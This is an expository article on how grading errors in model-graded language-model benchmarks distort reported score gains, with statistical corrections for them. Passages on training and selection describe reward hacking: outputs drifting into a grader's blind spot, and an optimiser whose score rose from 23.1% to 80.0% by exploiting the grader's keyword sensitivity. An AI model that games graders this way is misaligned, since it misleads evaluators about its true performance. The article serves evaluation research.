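# Error distributions in model-graded benchmarks and their effect on reported score gains

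## How a model-graded benchmark works and how a grade can be wrong

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A few lines of code can apply the rule to multiple-choice questions. No such code exists for a legal memo or a slide deck, and expert marking is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, professionals needed over an hour on average for each comparison between pieces of work. Many benchmarks therefore use a second language model to mark the answers, called a grader, judge, autograder or verifier. Some graders are general-purpose models with marking instructions in their prompt. Others are reward models, which developers train on human preferences to return a single number for any answer.

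The reported gain is the difference in benchmark score between two models, or between two versions of one model. It is calculated from the grader's verdicts, and graders make mistakes. Whether those mistakes affect the gain depends more on how they are distributed than on how many there are.

### From one answer to a headline score

The simplest format checks an answer against a key. One question in SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, asks how many UN Volunteers served across 54 United Nations missions, agencies, funds and programmes in 2019. The key was 8,282, and a model answered 8,333. The grader receives the question, the key and the answer, and returns one of three labels: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its original instructions required a number to match the key to the last significant figure, so it labelled the answer incorrect. Haas, Yona and colleagues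 (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, rewrote the key to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, which made 8,333 correct.

The benchmark's headline score is the harmonic mean of two shares calculated from the labels, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader at the time, these were 55.3% and 55.9%, which gives a score of 55.6; GPT-5 scored 52.3. On an intermediate version of the set with 1,073 questions, the new numeric ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. That increase is more than half the size of its final lead over GPT-5.

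A spreadsheet or a report can be partly right, so benchmarks of professional work tend to use a weighted rubric. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, had experts write about 71 criteria per task and give each a weight from 1 to 5. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished file in a sandbox, looks at the rendered pages, runs code on the contents and passes or fails each criterion. The task score is the weighted share of passes:

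score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and sⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If three criteria carry weights 5, 3 and 2 and a file meets the first and the last, it scores 7/10. Averaged over all tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9%. Some rubrics also subtract. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of finance and law questions, allow weights from −10 to +10, so that an answer loses points for, say, discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. They then clip the average to between 0 and 1.

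In the pairwise format, the grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Arena-Hard-Auto, a collection of difficult user prompts, uses this format. Its grading instructions, which *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces in shortened form, offer five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the usual protocol, in which one side is always a fixed baseline system, the order of the two answers is random, and a tie can count as half a win. Under that rule, a model that wins 55 comparisons out of 100, ties 10 and loses 35 has a win rate of 60%. GDPval compares a model's work with a human professional's, and experts rather than a model give the main verdicts. They rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as the professional's or better. Artificial Analysis has its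 own version of GDPval, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in which a panel of model graders compares outputs on 220 tasks. It converts the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that model rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy in the cases they could check, despite pairwise grading's reputation for rewarding style over substance. That is good evidence about the order of models, but a reported gain is the size of the gap between two models, which can be wrong even when their order is right.

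### Noise, systematic error and rare extreme error

Write V for an output's true quality, meaning the score it would get from the standard that the benchmark is meant to represent, usually careful human judgment. Write U for the grade and X for the grading error. Then

U = V + X

which is the notation of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a careful human would accept 8,333 volunteers, then V = 1, the original grader gave U = 0, and X = −1.

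True quality is only as well defined as the standard used to judge it. In the MKA grader study, the three experts who checked each deliverable agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, because the criteria are mostly factual checks. Experts comparing whole deliverables for GDPval agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's experimental automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In PRBench, the better model graders matched experts about as well as experts matched each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.60 compared with 0.59. When experts differ as much as they did in GDPval and PRBench, some of the apparent grading error is disagreement about true quality itself.

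The most harmless form of grading error is random noise, which raises one grade and lowers the next regardless of the answer. To find unstable grades, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each response ten times at a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random. If the noise averages zero, its effect on the mean score shrinks as the benchmark grows. If σ is its typical size on one question, the error in the mean over n questions is about σ/√n, so four times as many questions halve it. With right-or-wrong labels, errors may not average zero, because mislabeling a correct answer can only lower the score and mislabeling an incorrect one can only raise it. Whether these errors balance depends on the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it labels correct) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers it labels incorrect). Lee, Zeng and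 colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that some reported improvements may reflect the bias that results when they don't.

Systematic error depends on a feature of the output or of the model that wrote it, and adding more questions does not remove it. A uniform shift in scores is a related but milder problem. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated grader was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than human graders, and only 40% of its scores were within ten points of theirs. Averaging over many questions reduces the scatter but leaves the 6.4-point shift, which would cancel in a comparison of two models if the grader were equally lenient to both.

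Often there is no reason to expect a grader's error to be constant. HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and OpenAI published scores on it for its model gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4.1 as grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) regraded that model with Gemma-4-31B and got a score 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the hard subset and 6.4 points lower on the "consensus" subset. Because the shift changes sign between subsets, subtracting a constant can't correct it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) traced one cause of grading error. When GPT-4o graded single answers to finance, maths and reasoning questions without a reference answer, its kappa with human experts was 0.46 on questions it could answer itself and 0.16 on those it could not. A human-written reference raised the second figure to 0.81. Graders without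 a correct reference were also more likely to pass a wrong answer when it was their own.

A grader with rare extreme error is accurate on nearly all outputs but badly wrong on a small class of them. Average agreement with humans does not distinguish this pattern from the others. Suppose two models of equal true quality each answer 500 questions, and three graders score the answers from 0 to 1. Each grader differs from the human score by 0.02 on average.

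| Grader | Error on each answer | False gain of model 1 over model 2 | Most that selection or training can add to a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | +0.02 or −0.02 at random | About 0.1 points, less with more questions | 2 points |
| Biased | +0.04 on model 1's answers, none on model 2's | 4 points, however many questions | 4 points |
| Blind spot | None on 980 answers; +1 on 20 worthless ones, ten from each model | None | 100 points |

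The grader with the blind spot gives the fairest comparison on this test, because both models gain the same two points. But it is also the only one of the three graders that would give a perfect score to a model that produced nothing of value.

Published agreement figures seldom show which error pattern a grader has, but a breakdown of the errors helps. In the study, GPT-6 Luna agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 96.2% of the MKA criteria, with 2.4% false passes and 1.4% false fails. Singh and colleagues report that the false passes mainly reflect leniency in borderline cases, such as when the grader gave credit for an alternative value although the model had committed to a different one. A model could pick up the habit of mentioning alternative values.

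### Heavy tails, light tails and grades with a ceiling

Probability theory has a precise way to describe how common extreme errors are. The tail of a distribution is the chance Pr(X > x) of exceeding a value x, as x grows. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition: X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

exp(tx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

and light-tailed otherwise. In words, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Take a light-tailed error with Pr(X > x) = exp(−x). It exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and exceeds 20 about once in 485 million. A heavy-tailed error with Pr(X > x) = 1/x² (for x of at least 1) exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and 20 once in 400. If the error has the heavy tail and true quality does not, then a very high grade is most likely the work of a single huge error. Catastrophic Goodhart is the name Kwa and colleagues give to the worst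 outcome, in which the grade grows without limit while true quality stays no better than at the start.

The definition assumes that grades can grow without limit. Reward models usually return a number with no maximum, but grades from answer keys, rubrics and win rates are bounded. If U and V both lie between 0 and 1, the error X can never exceed 1, so Pr(X > x) is zero for any x above 1 and the error cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. No language model's grades can be strictly heavy-tailed either, because a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a distribution "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range. They also note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

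A ceiling keeps the grade from growing without limit, but true quality can still fall to zero while the grade rises to 1. For a bounded grade, the equivalent of a heavy tail in practice is a rare class of bad outputs that receives full marks.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether medical rubrics detect clinical errors. The researchers took answers by OpenAI's model o3, had another model insert one clinical error into each without changing the rest, and graded both versions against the same rubric. In one example the inserted error is a hundredfold dose, and the two scores are indistinguishable. Across three medical benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The rubrics separated the two versions best on HealthBench, where the original scored higher 59.9% of the time, counting a tie as half; chance would give 50%. Clinicians judged that the errors would change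 the diagnosis or treatment in 80.3% of reviews. Wrong doses were among the errors that clinicians agreed on most and the rubrics caught least. A rubric works best when one of its criteria names the fact that the error alters, but nobody can list every possible wrong dose in advance. Because the errors were planted, the results don't show how often models make them unprompted. A tie also means only that the damaged answer kept the original's score, which was not always full marks.

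### Distance from the base model

A blind spot does little damage while bad outputs of that class stay rare. Selection and training change how often a model produces them, and KL divergence measures the size of the change. For an original distribution Q and a new distribution P over the same outputs,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

with the sum running over all outputs x. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric, so the order matters.

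Suppose 1% of a model's answers are worthless but get full marks, and the other 99% are ordinary. If a new version raises the worthless share to 10%, its KL divergence from the original is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14 nats. The divergence is 1.61 nats at 50% and ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at 100%. If the original share were one in a million, the divergence at 100% would be 13.8 nats.

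The model from which training or selection starts is the base model, or reference policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a language model to score well with a reward model, developers usually maximise

E[U] − β · D(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model and E[U] is the average grade. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its price. The reasoning behind it is that a grader is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, so a model that stays near the base model should stay where grades mean something. In the two-outcome example, suppose ordinary answers get a grade of 0.6. Moving entirely to worthless answers raises the average grade by about 0.4. With β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.92 and the move does not pay; with β = 0.05 it is 0.23, and it does.

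Selection can shift outputs without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest grade. Patwardhan and colleagues did this with n = 4 and GPT-5 as grader, as one of several changes meant to improve GPT-5's own deliverables, and measured success by human preference. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on laboratory protocols, reports an expected best-of-k score, which keeps the highest rubric grade among k attempts, so the same grades select the answer and determine the reported score. If 1% of answers are worthless but get full marks, and ordinary answers never do, the highest-graded of 4 answers is worthless about 4% of the time, and the highest-graded of 100 about 63% of the time.

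Training a model against a grader can raise its scores substantially. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, against a pairwise grader. On Arena-Hard-V2, the trained model scored 97.2% on the hard prompts and 99.2% on creative writing, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 89.3%. When trained against a grader that scored answers one at a time, the same model scored 34.4% on the hard prompts and 85.6% on creative writing. Some of the 99.2% may be better writing and some may be X, but the proportions can't be determined from the score alone. How much of a reported gain is real improvement when the grader is imperfect and someone has chosen or trained the outputs to score well, and can a limit on KL divergence preserve that improvement?

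## How ordinary grading errors change scores and score differences

Suppose two models each answer the same questions once, nobody has selected or trained their outputs to score well with the grader, and the grader labels every answer correct or incorrect. Even then, the reported gain usually differs from the true gain. In this setting, a short formula gives the size of this error, and human labels can partly correct it.

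### The expected score

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The grader accepts a fraction q₁ of the correct answers and 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so the expected score is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ turns this into a straight line:

p = Jθ + (1 − q₀), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

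Lee and colleagues use q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 as their main example, which gives J = 0.6 and a score of 0.6θ + 0.3. Scores therefore range from 30% for a model that gets everything wrong to 90% for one that gets everything right. The grader inflates accuracies below 75% and deflates those above it. In general, the crossover is at an accuracy of (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), where false passes and false fails are equally common.

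When the grader's error rates are the same for two models, the constant 1 − q₀ cancels and the reported gain is J times the true gain. If true accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, reported accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. The models are ranked correctly, but the reported gain understates the true gain and is harder to distinguish from chance. If each model answers a separate sample of questions, detecting this rise takes about 2.6 times as many questions as it would with a perfect grader.

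### When the error rates depend on the model

Now suppose that accuracy stays at 50%, but the new model's wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader accepts 40% of them instead of 30%. The new score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%, which is five points above the old model's 60% even though accuracy hasn't changed. A true rise in accuracy to 58.3% with unchanged error rates would also give 65%, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

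For an old model A and a new model B, the reported gain is

p_B − p_A = J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + θ_B(q₁,B − q₁,A) − (1 − θ_B)(q₀,B − q₀,A)

The first term is the true gain, shrunk by J. The second and third terms come from changes in the grader's error rates and can be positive or negative. When the true gain is a few points, a change of a few points in an error rate can double or cancel the reported gain.

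*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a simulated drug trial in which three annotators record adverse events. The drug's true effect, as a regression coefficient, was 1.0. One annotator made random errors, which shrank the estimate to about 0.62. Another undercounted events only in the treatment group, which produced an estimate of 0.37, and the third undercounted only in the control group, which produced 1.43. Both selective annotators did better on aggregate measures of accuracy than the one who made random errors, yet their estimates were further from the true effect.

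A grader can also exaggerate a real difference. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a grader and a human rated raw decompiler output (source code reconstructed from a compiled program) and versions of it refined by a language model. Both preferred the refined version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the grader's score gap was 2.8 times the human's. With right-or-wrong labels, fixed error rates could not exaggerate a difference, because J never exceeds 1. These ratings were on a scale, so the grader might have used more of it than the human did, but the two disagreed almost entirely about the raw output. One human rater and 20 pairs are too few to show whether the grader or the human was wrong.

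Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a grader that agrees with humans on a share r of answers can still misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Even if GPT-6 Luna's 96.2% agreement with experts on MKA held for every model, it would guarantee the order only of models more than 7.6 points apart, but the top two were 1.4 points apart. In the worst case, every grading error on one model's answers raises its score and every error on the other's lowers it, which is unlikely, but a high agreement rate doesn't rule it out.

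Grading errors can even reverse a ranking. This happens, for example, when the grader's own answers are the key to a set of yes-or-no questions and the graded models are right wherever the grader is right. If the grader gets 80% right and a model gets 85% right, they agree on those 80% and on the 15% where both are wrong, so the model scores 95%. A better model, with 90% right, scores only 80 + 10 = 90%. Each additional correct answer lowers a model's score because the grader has that question wrong. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, 79% of which were right, as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the order of the top ten models changed considerably.

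### Correcting a score with human labels

Anyone who knows q₁ and q₀ can undo the distortion by solving the formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, it changes a reported score of 66% to (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 60%.

In practice the error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both humans and the grader have labelled. If it contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, and the grader also marks n test answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

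[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate; Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment for small samples. More model grading easily shrinks the first term, but shrinking the other two requires more human labels. Dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 2.8 when J is 0.6 and by 25 when it is 0.2.

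The number of calibration labels needed depends on the raw score. According to Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels, half of each kind, are enough for an interval narrower than ten points when the raw score is 30%. That is a favourable case, because a raw score of 30% corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, and the interval cannot extend below zero. At a raw score of 60%, the variance formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to ten points takes about 640. Comparing two separately calibrated models adds their variances, so even with 640 labels for each model, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about seven points either way.

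In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) likewise found that naive intervals around raw grades had 0% coverage in tests on 4,961 user prompts. Lee and colleagues also corrected the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Their intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to confirm a gain of a few points.

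Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study that supplements a small set of true measurements with machine predictions. It skips the error rates, measures the grader's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it:

corrected score = (average grade on the test set) − (average of grade minus human label on the calibration set)

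Suppose the grader passes 66% of the test answers. If it also passes 66% of the calibration answers, but human graders pass only 60% of them, the corrected score is 60%. The method works for both numerical grades and labels, and assumes nothing about how the grader reaches them.

A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human average on the calibration set. It then subtracts the grader's average on the calibration set from its average on the test set, and adds λ times the result. When the grader is uninformative, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

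Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for right-or-wrong labels, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any method can under their assumptions. Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance because it uses the calibration labels only to estimate the error rates and ignores what they reveal directly about the model's accuracy.

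Rogan–Gladen ignores the accuracy of the calibration answers, which is an advantage when those answers come from a weaker or stronger model than the one being tested. Suppose they come from the old model in the running example, which is right 50% of the time and scores 60%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts ten points from the new model's 66% and reports 56%, so the gain remains at six points. Rogan–Gladen recovers the new model's true accuracy of 60%. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation that held test accuracy at 50% and varied calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

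### Sharing one calibration set between models

This suggests that a developer could save labeling work by estimating the grader's error rates once, from one model's labeled answers, and reusing them for every later model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the error rates differ between the two models.

With shared rates, the corrected gain reduces to

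(p_B − p_A)/J

The correction stretches whatever difference the raw scores contain. It turns the six-point reported gain into the true ten points. But it also turns the five-point gain that came from nothing into 8.3 points, which is worse than no correction. If J_A and the other rates for model A serve for both models, the error in the corrected gain is

[θ_B(q₁,B − q₁,A) − (1 − θ_B)(q₀,B − q₀,A)]/J_A

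so a weak grader amplifies any mismatch. Changing the estimator does not help. Fiedler shows that a version of PPI++ with shared calibration needs λ = 1/J to be unbiased, and with that value it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula. A grader with a low J compresses true differences, and any method that restores them without labels for the new model must expand the errors too.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true scores differed by five points, with sensitivity equal to specificity. When the models' J differed by only 0.05, the shared correction's confidence intervals missed the true difference too often at moderate J, and more often as J fell. With the first model's J fixed at 0.3, the bias rose steadily as the gap in J widened. At a gap of 0.3, the corrected comparison had more bias and worse coverage than the raw one. PPI++ with separate calibration for each model kept coverage close to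 95% as J varied and was comparatively stable as the gap widened.

The results on real questions were worse. Fiedler had two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key determined which answers were actually correct. Fiedler used a third of the questions as the calibration set and took the shared error rates from Qwen's answers, treating Qwen as the existing model and Gemma 3 as the challenger. With Mistral Large as grader, the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen were as follows, in percentage points.

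| Subject | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen's answers | True lead | Raw grades | Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | PPI++, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. As grader, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from each model. The raw scores were therefore 69.9% for Gemma 3 and 82.6% for Qwen. Dividing the difference by Qwen's J of 0.38 put Gemma 3 behind by 33.0 points, with a 95% interval for the difference from −49.3 to −19.4. With Gemma 4 31B as grader, the corrected difference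 was −21.8 points and the interval again excluded zero, so both intervals favored the less accurate model.

Separate calibration avoided the false confidence but still didn't give a good answer. The Rogan–Gladen interval for biology ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated its lead at about three times the true 4.8 points, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true value. With twice as many calibration labels, the estimate was still 14.2. This is probably because J is so low that PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so any chance difference between the calibration questions and the test questions carries over into the estimate.

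On the law questions, the measured difference was nearly right by luck. Mistral Large gave the two models scores of 72.3% and 69.8%, when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the errors nearly cancelled, and the measured lead was 2.5 points when the true lead was 2.6. With a J of about 0.16 and the same error rates for both models, the measured lead would have been only 0.4 points.

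Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, shared calibration is indefensible. Shared calibration can still mislead when the interval includes zero. In the maths results, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead over a nearly equal model. These graders had no answer key and judged reasoning without its conclusion, so the distortions are probably larger than on a benchmark with good reference answers. Measured error rates vary widely between graders and tasks.

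A less rigid form of sharing lets the grader's bias depend on features of the answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, do this for pairwise comparisons. They model the log-odds that a grader prefers model i's answer to model j's as

c(θᵢ − θⱼ) + h(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here θ is a model's score on a scale fitted to human votes, and c measures how strongly the grader responds to differences on that scale. The function h captures bias from features x such as length and formatting. The method estimates c and h from older models that have human votes, then uses them to estimate θ for a new model that has none. On Chatbot Arena, it had the lowest error in estimated scores of the methods compared.

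The method can account for a new model writing longer answers than its predecessors, but not for a bias specific to that model that the features fail to capture. This second kind of change causes the problems in Fiedler's examples. Adding grader comparisons also cannot remove the uncertainty in the scale, which comes from the human votes.

Landesberg and Narayan use some labels to check the assumption instead. They take a small human-labelled sample from each new model and test whether the existing calibration is still unbiased for that model. If the test fails, as it did for an adversarial system in their experiments, the method does not report a score.

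### How many human labels a grader can save

If every new model needs its own human labels, the grader may save little work. Evaluators could instead have humans mark a random sample of answers and report the average. Dorner and colleagues compare the two approaches when humans label n answers and the grader can mark as many more as anyone likes. Let ρ be the correlation between the human and grader labels. They prove that no unbiased method can make the n human labels worth more than

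n/(1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. They then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the grader's agreement with humans is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. Under that condition a grader saves at most half of the human labels, however many answers it marks.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90% of its answers right, and the grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects a ninth of the correct ones. The grader then agrees with humans on 90% of answers, which equals the model's true accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects 200, half of them wrongly. The squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human labels is 0.44, so each human label counts as 1.8 labels.

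The theorem assumes right-or-wrong labels, questions drawn uniformly at random, and an unbiased estimator that treats the grader as a black box. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graders that return probabilities, but only for prediction-powered estimators. The theorem also assumes that the grader errs at least as often as the model it grades, which is the most important assumption in practice. If the grader makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε.

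That condition suits a benchmark where grading is about as hard as answering much better than it suits a detailed rubric. The top model on MKA missed about 27% of the weighted criteria and GPT-6 Luna misjudged 3.8% of them, which puts the limit on the savings factor at roughly 14, though actual savings can be far smaller. In Dorner and colleagues' main tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot prompts, the best possible factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

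Newer models still have this problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another, giving 56 grader–model pairs on each benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, using a model grader reduced the number of human labels needed, compared with marking a random sample directly, for only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, it did so for none. The best pair was GPT-5.5 grading the small Llama-3.1-8B, where each human label was worth 1.45 labels from direct marking.

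Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct marking. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would be right 80.5% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points below Claude Sonnet 5, and have a J of zero.

Choi and colleagues base this comparison on the Rogan–Gladen correction, which, unlike PPI++ with the best λ, can do worse than human labels alone. Their count therefore partly reflects their choice of estimator. The correction in the running example also does worse than human labels alone, since its ten-point interval took 640 calibration labels but would take about 384 if humans marked the answers directly. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan–Gladen can beat direct marking only if both exceed about 85%. It could not beat direct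 marking with any of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. It could with GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

An evaluator with very few labels can also accept a small bias in exchange for less variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's accuracy and the grader's two error rates together by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable. It restricts each error rate to a range calculated from the human labels, which narrows as those labels accumulate. If the grader accepted 6 of 20 wrong answers, the default 75% range for the false-pass rate would run from about 21% to 43%. This restriction prevents the method from choosing an implausible error rate because it fits the large set of grader-only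 labels slightly better.

On a set of toxic comments and a set of chatbot safety labels, the constraint lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard methods, including PPI++. Grouping answers by the grader's confidence and using separate error rates for each group raised the reduction to as much as 30%. Improvements were largest when human labels were scarcest. Because mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels.

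The ranges can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. If that value is wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data is added, while its advantage in variance fades, so an unconstrained estimate eventually does better. In practice, they take the ranges from the same labels as the estimate, a case their analysis doesn't cover. The method also assumes that the human-labelled answers and the answers scored only by the grader come from the same model, so it can't reuse labels from an earlier model.

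### Error rates that change with the outputs

Specificity is an average over the wrong answers a model produces, so it can change even when the grader doesn't. The calculations above treat it, like sensitivity, as a property of the grader that a calibration set can measure. Suppose the grader accepts 30% of ordinary wrong answers, and 1% of the wrong answers fall in a blind spot where it accepts everything. Its specificity is 69.3%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a model that is right half the time scores about 60%. If training then moves all of the model's wrong answers into the blind spot, specificity falls to zero and the score rises to 95%, although the model is still right half the time. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the original error rates would estimate the model's true accuracy at 108%.

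An impossible value like that is a warning sign, but a smaller shift would produce a plausible one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it found phrasing that exploited the grader's sensitivity to keywords. Nothing in its history had pointed to that weakness. An old calibration set would not have revealed the change in error rates, since they can rise during training as a model finds answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

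## Theory of choosing outputs by an imperfect grade

In the simplest mathematical model of selection, a developer samples outputs from a language model and keeps those whose grade U = V + X reaches a threshold t, where V is true quality and X is grading error. The average true quality of the outputs kept is E[V | U ≥ t]. Raising t raises their average grade, but whether it also raises their average quality depends on how X is distributed.

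Kwa and colleagues study this model alongside the KL penalty, for which they prove parallel theorems. The model describes filtering exactly and best-of-n sampling fairly well, since choosing the best of 100 answers is much like keeping the top 1%. It is only a rough guide to training, which changes a language model in less orderly ways.

### Normally distributed errors

Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the grading error is independent of it and normal with mean 0 and variance s². The grade then has variance 1 + s², and its covariance with V is 1. For jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line, with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the known variable. Therefore

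E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + s²)

On average, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of a high grade reflects the output's quality, and the rest is error. If s is 0.5, an output with a grade of 3 has an expected quality of 2.4; if s is 1, its expected quality is 1.5. The fraction is the same for every grade, so stricter selection always raises expected quality, and anyone who knows s can discount the gain from selection by a fixed proportion.

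Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors correlated with quality. If V and X have covariance c, the share under strict selection becomes (1 + c)/(1 + s² + 2c). They assume that quality varies more than error, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, the share can be negative even when errors are normal. With an error variance of 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25, so the outputs with the highest grades are worse than average.

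### Why a huge grade usually means a huge error

An output with a grade above 20 could be superb, or it could be ordinary with a very large error. Which is more likely depends on how much one extra point of quality raises an output's chance of passing that threshold. With the heavy-tailed error Pr(X > x) = 1/x², an output of quality 1 is only 11% more likely to pass than an output of quality 0, because it needs an error above 19 instead of 20. But if quality is standard normal, outputs of quality 1 are 39% rarer than outputs of quality 0. The small advantage doesn't make up for this, so most outputs with a grade above 20 are ordinary ones with a huge error. At a threshold of 200, the advantage shrinks to 1%, and selecting by grade barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

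A standard normal error reverses the comparison. An error above 19 is about 300 million times as likely as an error above 20, which far outweighs the rarity of the extra point of quality.

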